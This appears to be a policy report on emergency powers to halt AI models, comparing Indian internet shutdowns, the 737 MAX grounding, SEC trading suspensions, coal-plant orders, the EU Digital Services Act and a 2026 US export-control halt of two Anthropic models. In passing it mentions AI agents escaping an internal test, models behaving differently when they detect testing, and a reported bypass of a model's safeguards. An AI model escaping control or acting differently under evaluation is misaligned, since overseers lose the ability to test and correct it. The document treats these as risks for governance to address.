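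Americans are more supportive of stopping AI. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. Six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity". The poll followed a summer of incidents involving rogue AI systems, so some of this support may fade. It is also easier to support a general pause than an order that shuts down a model people use at work. Legislators drafting a law authorising such orders would learn more from a poll that specified who could give them, on what evidence and for how long.

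### Why these averages may not predict halt orders

The studies mix wars, floods, terrorism and epidemics, and the results differ by type of emergency. Ginsburg and Versteeg conclude that theories of emergency government are based on national security crises and may not fit a pandemic well. A dangerous AI model would be a different kind of emergency from either.

Ministers would also have different reasons to abuse a halt order. Bjørnskov and Voigt's explanation depends on what leaders gain, such as freedom from parliament or the press, and halting a model gives a minister neither. A minister might still use the power to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help its competitor. An index of democracy would probably not capture that kind of abuse.

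The studies also treat each country in a given year as one case. A halt law might produce several orders in a year, some justified and some not, against the same three or four developers. To judge such a law, researchers would need a record of each order, including the evidence behind it, how long it lasted and why it ended.

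## India's temporary suspensions of internet services

Indian officials have long responded to expected riots and large protests by ordering telecom companies to temporarily cut mobile data, and sometimes all internet access, in a neighbourhood, a district or a whole state. They do this without proclaiming an emergency, so Article 19 stays in force and each order is an ordinary restriction, as an American halt order on an AI model would be. These suspensions are therefore a closer precedent than India's three national emergencies.

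### Who orders a suspension and who reviews it

Before 2017, local magistrates cut internet access under section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general power to prevent disorder. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017) moved the decision up to the home secretary, the civil servant who runs the national home ministry or a state's home department. If the home secretary cannot act in time, another senior official may issue the order, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A committee of three senior civil servants then reviews the order.

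Authorities may suspend internet services in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety. The 1885 statute behind the 2017 rules defined neither term. When the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology asked what the terms covered, the telecoms department replied by quoting the section that contains them (*Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact*, 2021). The Telecommunications Act 2023 keeps the same two grounds (Agrawal, *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*, 2024).

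In January 2020 the Supreme Court added its own requirements to the 2017 rules, and that November the government limited suspension orders to 15 days. The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) then replaced the 2017 rules.

| | 2017 rules | After the changes of 2020 | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Home secretary, central or state | No change | No change |
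| Publication | Not mentioned | The court requires it | The rules require it |
| Longest single order | No limit | 15 days | 15 days |
| Alternatives | Not mentioned | The court requires the least restrictive measure | The official must first consider other reasonable means |
| First review | Within five working days | No change | Within five days |
| Later reviews | None | Within every seven working days, by order of the court | None |
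| Committee's power | To record its findings | No change | To set the order aside |
| Successive orders | Not mentioned | The court allows them if they follow its ruling | Not mentioned |

The 2024 rules improve on the old ones in most respects. An official must now specify the area and the type of service, and the review committee can cancel an order instead of only recording an opinion. But the rules do not include the repeated reviews that the court ordered. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* pointed out that the draft did not require the committee to publish its findings, and the final version does not either.

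The review committees' lack of independence is the larger problem. A state's home secretary cannot sit on that state's committee, and the Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, chairs the central one. But every member works for the government whose order the committee is reviewing.

### What the Supreme Court required in Anuradha Bhasin

On 5 August 2019, the central government cut phone and internet services across Jammu and Kashmir as it revoked the state's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor who said she could not publish for two months, went to court. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet as it does elsewhere. Nobody had argued that internet access is itself a fundamental right, so the judges left that question open.

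Any suspension must therefore be proportionate. Officials must have a legitimate aim, look for alternatives, choose the least restrictive measure, and have evidence that a court can examine. The area and length of a suspension must also match what the situation requires.

The government said it lacked the technology to block social media while leaving other services on. The judges rejected this argument because it would give officials a "free pass" to cut off the whole internet every time. They said the state should at least have tried to find out whether a narrower measure was feasible. Anthropic had a similar problem sorting its users by nationality in June 2026. A regulator that followed the Indian ruling would have asked the company whether it could do this before issuing the order.

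The 2017 rules didn't mention publication, but the court also required officials to publish every suspension order, because people need to see an order to challenge it. It ruled out indefinite suspensions and, because the rules then had no time limit, told the review committees to re-examine each suspension at least every seven working days.

The ruling did much less for the people who had brought the case. The government had shown the court only eight of its orders, and Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* notes that the judges did not penalise it for withholding the rest. The judges told officials to review their own orders and revoke any that broke the new requirements. The Wire complained that the court never explained why it could not strike down restrictions it considered unreasonable. In May 2020, three petitioners returned to the court because the government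 was still limiting mobile internet to slow 2G speeds, and the court referred the question to a special committee of officials (Supreme Court of India, 2020).

### How 15-day orders can last for 550 days

The government reconnected Jammu and Kashmir in stages. In January 2020 it let verified users reach a list of approved websites over 2G, according to SFLC.in, an Indian legal services group. In March it dropped the list but kept the speed limit. It did not restore 4G throughout the territory until 5 February 2021. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that tracks shutdowns, counts 550 days of partial or no connectivity, including 213 with no internet. The 213 days seem to run until March 2020, so they probably include some weeks when people could use the approved websites.

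The territory's home department issued the last of these orders on 22 January 2021, restricting mobile data again after 536 days of restrictions. NDTV reported that the order was due to run until 6 February, exactly the 15 days the law allowed. The 15-day limit had begun on 10 November 2020, and six full-length orders would have covered the 87 days of restrictions that remained. Had the limit applied from August 2019, 37 consecutive full-length orders would have covered all 550 days.

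The home secretary signs each order in such a chain and sends it to the review committee within a day. The committee meets within five days and decides whether that order meets the statutory test. Shortly before day 15, the home secretary signs another order and the count restarts. The rules don't require anyone to total the days across orders.

The courts could do so, because a restriction that is proportionate at first may become disproportionate as it continues. But a challenger has to find the order, file a case and get a hearing before the order expires and is replaced. The Supreme Court took 158 days from the start of the Kashmir shutdown to rule on it, long enough for ten full 15-day orders. In that judgment, the Court called repeated orders under section 144 an abuse of power but did not say the same of repeated suspension orders. It missed an opportunity, since the reasoning seems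 to apply equally to both.

The time limit may still have helped end the restrictions. The government restored 4G less than three months after the limit took effect, and having to sign a new order every fortnight could have made officials reconsider whether they still needed it. However, the order that ended the restrictions, quoted in JURIST's *India government restores 4G internet in Jammu and Kashmir* (2021), cites the advice of the special committee and a review of security instead. It came one day before the previous order would have expired anyway.

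Most shutdowns are too short for a 15-day limit to matter. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* recorded 916 shutdowns worldwide, nearly half of them in India, and 70.8 per cent lasted a day or less. The limit is meant for the rare long shutdown, but in Kashmir officials could avoid it by renewing their orders. American officials have also extended short emergency orders by renewing them. A time limit does little unless someone outside the government can refuse the next order. An AI law could cap the total time a model stays halted on the same evidence, or require a judge's approval for the second order. Either rule would have applied to Kashmir within weeks.

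### What officials publish and record

India's internet shutdowns have become less frequent. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), an annual count for the digital rights group Access Now, lists 65 in India in 2025, across 12 states and territories. That was India's lowest total since 2017. Myanmar had at least 95, and no other country had more than 20. The count relies on news reports, personal accounts and technical measurements, so it may miss some shutdowns, especially small ones.

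Outsiders have to count the shutdowns, which is odd because every lawful shutdown begins with a written order. In 2021 the parliamentary committee found that the central government kept no records of shutdowns. According to ThePrint, the committee also said that officials had "grossly misused" the rules. The telecoms department had still not started keeping records when the committee followed up, according to Business Standard's *Parl panel pulls up DoT on internet shutdowns*. The department had argued that policing is a matter for the states. Without a central record, parliament can't tell how many orders officials renewed or how often a review committee objected.

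Many states also ignored the Supreme Court's instruction to publish their shutdown orders. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) cites 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024 and reports that most of the state governments responsible did not publish their orders. Orders that do become public are often vague, and an Internet Society analysis criticised them for lacking a clear and specific justification.

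The rules themselves have required the government to publish suspension orders since November 2024. But when the central government cut mobile internet around Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, until 6 p.m. on 20 July 2026, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a campaign group, said that the government had not made the order public, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar* (2026). Neither this requirement nor the earlier version of it has an automatic penalty. A stronger rule would make an unpublished order void, so that telecom companies could safely refuse to carry it out.

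### Whether shutdowns keep the peace

The government argues that rumours and calls to violence spread faster than the police can respond, and that a short, local shutdown gives the police time. The Supreme Court accepted in 2020 that terrorists could use the internet and that the danger in Kashmir might not have passed. The telecoms department told the parliamentary committee that people can still call and text during an internet shutdown. That is usually true, but in August 2019 the government cut off telephones in Kashmir as well.

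The government made its most recent defence after a protest in Delhi on 10 October 2026 against the Chief Election Commissioner. The police had refused permission, but the organisers said they would go ahead. At the police's request, the home ministry suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometres of Raisina Hill, the seat of government. Hindustan Times' *Not just Jantar Mantar, internet suspended at 8 other locations* (2026) reports that the ministry also cut mobile internet for ten hours within 500 metres of eight other sites. These orders were far narrower than the Kashmir shutdown, which suggests that the technical obstacles of 2019 were not permanent.

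The day before the protest, the Supreme Court had told the authorities not to stop all trains into the city. Roy reports in *Prima facie contempt case made out over Delhi Metro restrictions during protests* that the court held a special hearing on Sunday 11 October and found an apparent case of contempt, mainly over limits on the Delhi Metro. Home Secretary Govind Mohan apologised but denied wilful defiance, according to Business Standard's *Govt apologises to SC over October 10 Delhi curbs, denies wilful defiance* (2026). The government also asked the court to let it keep suspending internet services where the law allows. Courts can evidently act within a day, but internet services had already been restored by then.

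Prokerala's *Govt defends Oct 10 Delhi internet shutdown before SC* (2026) reports that the government cited the July protest as part of its reason for acting in October. But the government had cut mobile internet in July too, so the July protest is not evidence of what happens when mobile internet stays on. Comparing places with and without shutdowns has the same selection problem as the studies of emergencies, because officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble. Researchers would need to compare similar towns facing similar threats, which would require the missing records. The parliamentary committee's follow-up report expressed concern that shutdowns were frequent although nobody had studied them empirically.

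The costs are easier to see, but the estimates are rough. The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce put business losses after the blackout at more than $5.3 billion, according to The Next Web. The chamber represents the businesses that lost money, and its figure does not separate losses caused by the shutdown from those caused by curfews and other restrictions in the same period. Top10VPN, a research group in London, estimated that shutdowns cost the whole of India $2.8 billion in 2020, according to TRT World. The two estimates cover different periods, but the figure for a single territory is nearly twice the national one, so it is hard to believe both. Even a much smaller loss would need a clear benefit to justify it.

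### Blocking a service and halting a model

Indian officials use section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000 to block individual websites and apps. The Supreme Court of India has upheld this power, and it said in Anuradha Bhasin that section 69A covers particular websites, not the internet as a whole. A committee normally considers a blocking request before the IT ministry acts. Under rules issued in 2009, the ministry's top official can order an interim block in an emergency without first going to the committee or hearing the site's owner. The committee must then receive the case within 48 hours, and the official confirms or revokes the block after hearing its advice.

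This procedure requires an early review, but a confirmed block has no expiry date. The 2009 rules also keep blocking requests and orders confidential, whereas officials have to publish suspension orders. In June 2020 the government used section 69A to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps as an interim measure, and in January 2021 it made the block permanent.

People also find ways around blocks, often with a VPN, which disguises a user's location. In December 2025 officials in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs for two months. Rosson and Anthonio report that police enforced the ban partly by searching phones for banned apps, and penalised around 800 users. If India blocked a popular AI model, it might end up policing the model's users as well as its developer.

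India has no law that specifically lets an authority halt an AI model. The IT ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 relied mainly on existing statutes and, as guidelines, could not create such a power. In March 2024, the ministry told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models to the public, but it dropped that requirement within two weeks.

An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model today would therefore probably use section 69A. A block could keep most Indian users away from a chatbot's website if the danger fell under one of the section's grounds, such as public order or the security of the state. It would not stop a foreign developer from training the model or running it internally, or stop people in India from using weights they had already downloaded.

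## Emergency orders in aviation, finance, energy and online platforms

Regulators of aircraft, securities and power plants can act against a single product or company in an emergency. Their orders are ordinary restrictions, like India's internet suspensions, but they come from agencies with technical staff and directly affect far fewer people. The same would be true of a halt order on an AI model.

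| | Aircraft grounding (US) | Trading suspension (US) | Section 202(c) order (US) | Article 36 decision (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The aviation regulator finds an air safety emergency that needs immediate action | The securities regulator thinks the public interest and investors' protection require it | War, or the energy secretary finds an electricity emergency | Extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health |
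| Longest single order | No limit | Ten days | 90 days if it may conflict with environmental law | Three months |
| Renewal | Not needed | Not on the same facts | Allowed, 90 days at a time | Up to three more months |
| Route to an end | The regulator rescinds it once it is no longer necessary | Expiry | Expiry, if the secretary does not renew | Expiry or early revocation |
| Example | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Canadian Javelin, 1973–76 | Campbell coal plant, since 2025 | None known |

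### Aviation: the grounding of the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reports that regulators in dozens of countries grounded the aircraft while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still vouching for its safety.

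The FAA changed its mind on 13 March. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and better satellite data on the flight path, which showed some similarities between the crashes. The FAA acted on "the possibility of a shared cause" without claiming to know what had gone wrong. This was enough because the statute requires only a finding that an emergency exists and needs immediate action. If the law had required proof of the cause, the aircraft would probably have kept flying for months. An AI regulator might also have to act on a few incidents that look alike.

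The order banned US airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could land. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, including the tests needed to certify a new design. A halt order on an AI model would need a similar exception, or nobody could show that the model had become safe. But the exception would need strict conditions, since OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test in July 2026.

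The order had no expiry date, and its condition for rescission was loose. The FAA would rescind or modify the order, "as appropriate", if it determined that the ban was no longer necessary to address the emergency. The order could not list the repairs that Boeing had to make, because nobody yet knew what they were. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

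The FAA wrote the detailed test for lifting the grounding later. It concluded that the two accidents had a common cause, which Flying's *FAA Approves 737 Max Service* links to a faulty flight-control system called MCAS. In August 2020 it invited public comments on a draft airworthiness directive, which set out the corrective work and would be binding once final. It approved Boeing's new design on 17 November. The next day it issued the final directive and rescinded the grounding, 616 days after imposing it.

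The rescission, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), lifted the ban at once for newly certified aircraft, which would have the new design, and for foreign aircraft in US airspace. The ban on the existing US fleet ended only when the directive took legal effect, and the directive required owners to do the corrective work before the next flight. Pilots also needed new training, and the FAA set the minimum standard for it on the day of the rescission, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). As in France, a permanent rule replaced an emergency measure, but this rule covered only the fault behind the emergency, while France kept broad police powers.

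Flying reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected to the FAA's review of the repairs, alleging close ties between the agency and Boeing. The FAA replied that aviation authorities around the world had also examined the design. Outside checks like these matter when the agency lifting the ban is the one that originally approved the product.

### Finance: ten-day suspensions and SEC v. Sloan

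The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, may suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days if it thinks the public interest and the protection of investors require it. It does not have to warn the company or hold a hearing first. Because the SEC can act on its opinion alone, the time limit is the main protection for companies and shareholders.

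In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in shares of Canadian Javelin, apparently over misleading press releases, and kept renewing the suspension for almost 14 months. It suspended trading again in April 1975, after Canadian police had begun investigating alleged manipulation of the share price. It issued 37 consecutive orders, the last of which lapsed in May 1976.

Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares and had traded heavily in them, sued and represented himself. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its authority.

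The SEC had argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order separately, so it could issue another whenever it decided again that a suspension was needed. Justice Rehnquist, writing for six of the justices, thought this was a possible reading of the statute but not the natural one. He read ten days as the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". The SEC might be able to suspend trading again if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme, but it could not get another ten days by deciding again that the first scheme justified a suspension.

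Rehnquist also relied on the rest of the statute. Where Congress allowed longer measures, such as suspending a security's registration for up to 12 months, it required notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If the SEC could renew ten-day orders forever, it would have little reason to use those slower procedures. He therefore saw the short suspension as a way to act in an emergency while preparing a longer-lasting remedy. When the SEC complained that the other remedies took time and evidence, he answered that Congress had already weighed this and concluded that ten days was enough to gather the evidence. After the ten days, the SEC could also publish what it knew and let investors judge.

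The SEC had renewed orders in this way since 1944, and a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963. The majority thought neither fact could change the meaning of the text. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that one suspension had lasted 13 years and that the SEC never seemed to publish its reasons. He thought that even a year's suspension without notice or a hearing violated basic due process, an objection that can be made only where rights remain in force. Justice Blackmun was less sure about the outcome, because Congress had known of the practice and he thought it might have left the SEC some room for restrained use of successive suspensions.

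The suspension had ended by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The court ruled anyway, because orders this short would always expire before a judge could fully consider them, and the company was likely to face more. If courts dismissed cases whenever the order had expired, an agency could avoid review indefinitely by keeping each order short. India's internet suspensions raise the same problem.

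Sloan exposes a weakness in requiring a fresh finding before each renewal. The SEC decided 36 times in a row, once every ten days, that the suspension was still necessary. An official who signed the first order is unlikely to conclude a few days later that it was a mistake, especially if the official can keep the reasons secret. A stricter AI law could forbid a second emergency order unless the regulator had new evidence.

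However, a danger can continue without producing new evidence. A model that can help people make a pathogen is as dangerous on the eleventh day as on the first. A ban on renewal is only safe if the regulator can hold a hearing and replace the emergency order with a longer one before it expires. The SEC had such procedures. An AI law that copied the ten-day limit without providing a longer-term procedure would allow a dangerous model back on the market when the order expired.

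### Energy: the 90-day orders for the Campbell plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Department of Energy order power plants to run. Such an order does the opposite of a halt order but raises similar legal problems. The department can use the power in wartime, or when the energy secretary determines that "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or generating facilities, or "other causes". An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary may renew it for 90 days at a time for as long as they consider necessary. Because the statute expressly allows renewal, the reasoning in Sloan is of limited use against renewed orders.

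The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned replacements, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Shortly before that date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. *DOE Order No. 202-26-39*, the sixth in the series, lists the end dates of the first five: 21 August and 19 November 2025, then 17 February, 18 May and 16 August 2026. The sixth ran until 14 November, and Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026) reports a seventh.

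If the seventh order runs its full term, to 12 February 2027, the plant will have stayed open 622 days past its planned closure. The 737 MAX grounding, which had no expiry date, lasted about as long.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first order in court. Consumers Energy joined the case only to protect its right to recover its costs. According to Utility Dive, by December 2025 the company had spent about $254 million keeping the plant running and earned $119 million from it. It asked a federal regulator to let it recover the remaining $135 million from the region's electricity customers. Its spending has since passed $300 million, as Walton reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026). An AI developer under a halt order probably could not pass its losses on to others, so it would have a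 much stronger reason to sue.

The challengers won on 11 September 2026, by a vote of 3–0 according to Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle's *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (2026). In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Pillard of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the power applies only when inadequate electricity supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department in particular. She treated section 202(c) as a last resort because states are responsible for planning their own supply and earlier parts of section 202 offer other ways to deal with shortages. The court defined "emergency" itself instead of leaving the definition to the secretary. It warned that the department's broader reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland,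 *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

The order that the court set aside had expired more than a year earlier. On 13 November the department issued the seventh order, and the plant stayed open. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) states that the conditions behind the original order "persist" and cites a report by federal and industry reliability bodies on the previous winter's storms. Energy Secretary Chris Wright added that keeping such plants available had prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Spare capacity surely helps in a storm, but that is true of almost any power plant in almost any winter, so it is hard to see how this argument fits the court's narrower definition of an emergency.

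Opponents have to contest each renewal separately. After the Department of Energy issued the sixth order, Michigan's attorney general announced a request for the department to rehear it (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order*, 2026). Environmental groups are considering their options against the seventh. An AI law could avoid this by requiring the regulator, once a court has set an order aside, to get the court's permission before issuing another on the same grounds.

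After its order for the Campbell plant, the Department of Energy issued similar orders for plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). Utility Dive reported that by May 2026 the department had covered five plants besides Campbell and reissued every order before it expired. Michigan's attorney general, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*, claims that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from its operator or a local government body. If that is right, a rarely used emergency power became a routine tool of energy policy within about a year, without any change to the statute.

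### Online platforms: an unused crisis power

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives the European Commission an emergency power over software companies. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take proportionate measures against it, and report back.

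The Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The measures can last at most three months. The Commission can end them early or, on another recommendation from the board, extend them by up to three months. The text is unclear on whether it can extend them more than once.

EU legislators added the article in the final negotiations, after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Commission does not appear to have used it since. When violent and false posts spread widely after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the Commission could not use the article because the board it depends on did not yet exist. The Commission used its ordinary powers instead, sending formal questions to X, Meta and TikTok and opening an investigation of X that December. The episode suggests that a regulator with good ordinary powers may seldom need an emergency one. It also shows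 the risk of making an emergency power depend on a body that does not yet exist.

Article 36 does not let the Commission switch off a platform, and each company chooses its own measures. A similar power would be too weak for an AI model that was actively causing harm, but it might suit a less urgent problem, because the developer will usually know better than the regulator which restriction would work.

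Another part of the Act is closer to a halt order. If a service keeps breaking the rules, causes serious harm and is involved in a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, a national regulator can ask a court to block access to it for four weeks. The court may allow four-week extensions but must cap their number. The officials who renewed Kashmir's internet restrictions faced no such limit, and neither did the US energy secretary. A single sentence would be enough to add this limit to an AI bill.

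### What ended the orders, and where AI differs

Only the 737 MAX grounding ended because the regulator was satisfied that engineers had fixed the problem. The Canadian Javelin suspensions ended when the SEC stopped renewing them, nine days after Sloan filed his second case. The Supreme Court's ruling two years later only stopped the SEC from continuing the practice. The Campbell orders remain in force because the energy secretary keeps renewing them, despite six expiry dates and a defeat in court. As in Canada, the judges had more influence on future orders than on the orders they were reviewing.

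These cases are too few to show that expiry dates are useless, but a technical condition gives the people affected by an order a way to end it themselves, which an expiry date does not. Boeing and its customers were losing money and wanted the grounding to end, and once the FAA had identified the fault, Boeing knew what it had to prove. Michigan's regulators had already approved replacements for the Campbell plant, and nothing else the state could build or demonstrate would oblige the secretary to stop issuing orders.

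An AI regulator could copy the FAA only if it could define what counts as a repair. Aviation has long had agreed safety standards. The investigators had wreckage and flight data to examine, and engineers could change the faulty system and then test it in the air. Frontier AI has few agreed safety tests. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so after retraining a model they may struggle to tell whether the fault has gone or has only stopped appearing in tests. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

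How much this matters depends on the danger. If a regulator halts a model because users have found a way around its safeguards, the rescission condition could be that independent testers try that method and variations on it and fail. A condition is much harder to write for a model that is simply very good at breaking into computer systems, because removing that skill could also make it worse at ordinary programming. The regulator might then have to set conditions on who can use the model and how closely the developer monitors those users, much as the FAA required new pilot training as well as new software.

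AI models also change much faster than aircraft. A 737 can fly for decades, so the grounded planes were worth repairing even after 616 days. A frontier model could be obsolete by then, and its developer might prefer to release a successor instead of fixing it. The FAA's order named two aircraft models, and Boeing could not sell a new version without the agency's approval. A halt order that named one AI model might not cover a slightly retrained copy released a week later under another name, so the order would need to cover the halted weights and anything the developer derives from them.

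## Governments that have halted AI models already in use

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use. The controls lasted 18 days. Governments in Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia have also restricted AI services over concerns about privacy and sexual images. All these orders were ordinary restrictions, not emergency suspensions of rights.

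### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, partly from a source at Anthropic, that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. Anthropic did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's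 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than four days after Fable 5 went on the market.

According to the letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

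The letter did not restrict Americans' access, but they lost it because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that already verified its users' identities could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter might have only partly halted another company's model.

The order also made it harder to fix the problem. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it still allowed test flights. Lutnick's letter made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees, who had to wait two weeks for permission. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

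### Two accounts of why it happened

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a copy of the letter, in which the official reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Lutnick did not explain how. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that it had to work out for itself that the concern was the reported flaw in Fable 5.

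Officials gave a fuller account outside the letter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware). Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and acted only as a last resort. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that the company failed to honour an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed ten days earlier.

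Security agencies also had earlier concerns. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the flaw, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion.

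Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. It later reported that at least eight other models, some much weaker, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. A source told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

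Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic argued that this flaw gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Officials worried about the capabilities the safeguards restricted, because they considered Mythos more dangerous than anything else on the market, and Anthropic itself had said the model was too risky to release widely. The government's concern was reasonable, because a safeguard that fails harmlessly once could fail badly the next time.

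But on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but if the centre rated the old ones so highly, Commerce needed to explain why this flaw was an emergency, and it has published no explanation.

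### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Some observers suspected the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American business. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) dates the label to February, while Fortune (2026) dates it to March. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

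There is some evidence for retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks had previously accused the company of being "woke" and of exaggerating AI risks to win favourable regulation, though he denied any connection with the dispute. The government sent no such letter to any other developer, although Anthropic said rival models could do what Fable 5 had done.

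The evidence against a vendetta is at least as good as the evidence for one. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. Relations had improved in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the first release of Mythos. Officials had a reason for treating the model differently, and they lifted the controls within three weeks.

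Retaliation therefore looks unlikely to be the whole explanation, though hostility may have made officials quicker to act and less willing to listen. The government did not release its evidence, so it is hard to say more. Ministers are much easier to defend against a charge of retaliation if they publish a test and apply it to every developer.

### How export law became a power to halt a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has usually aimed them at specific customers.

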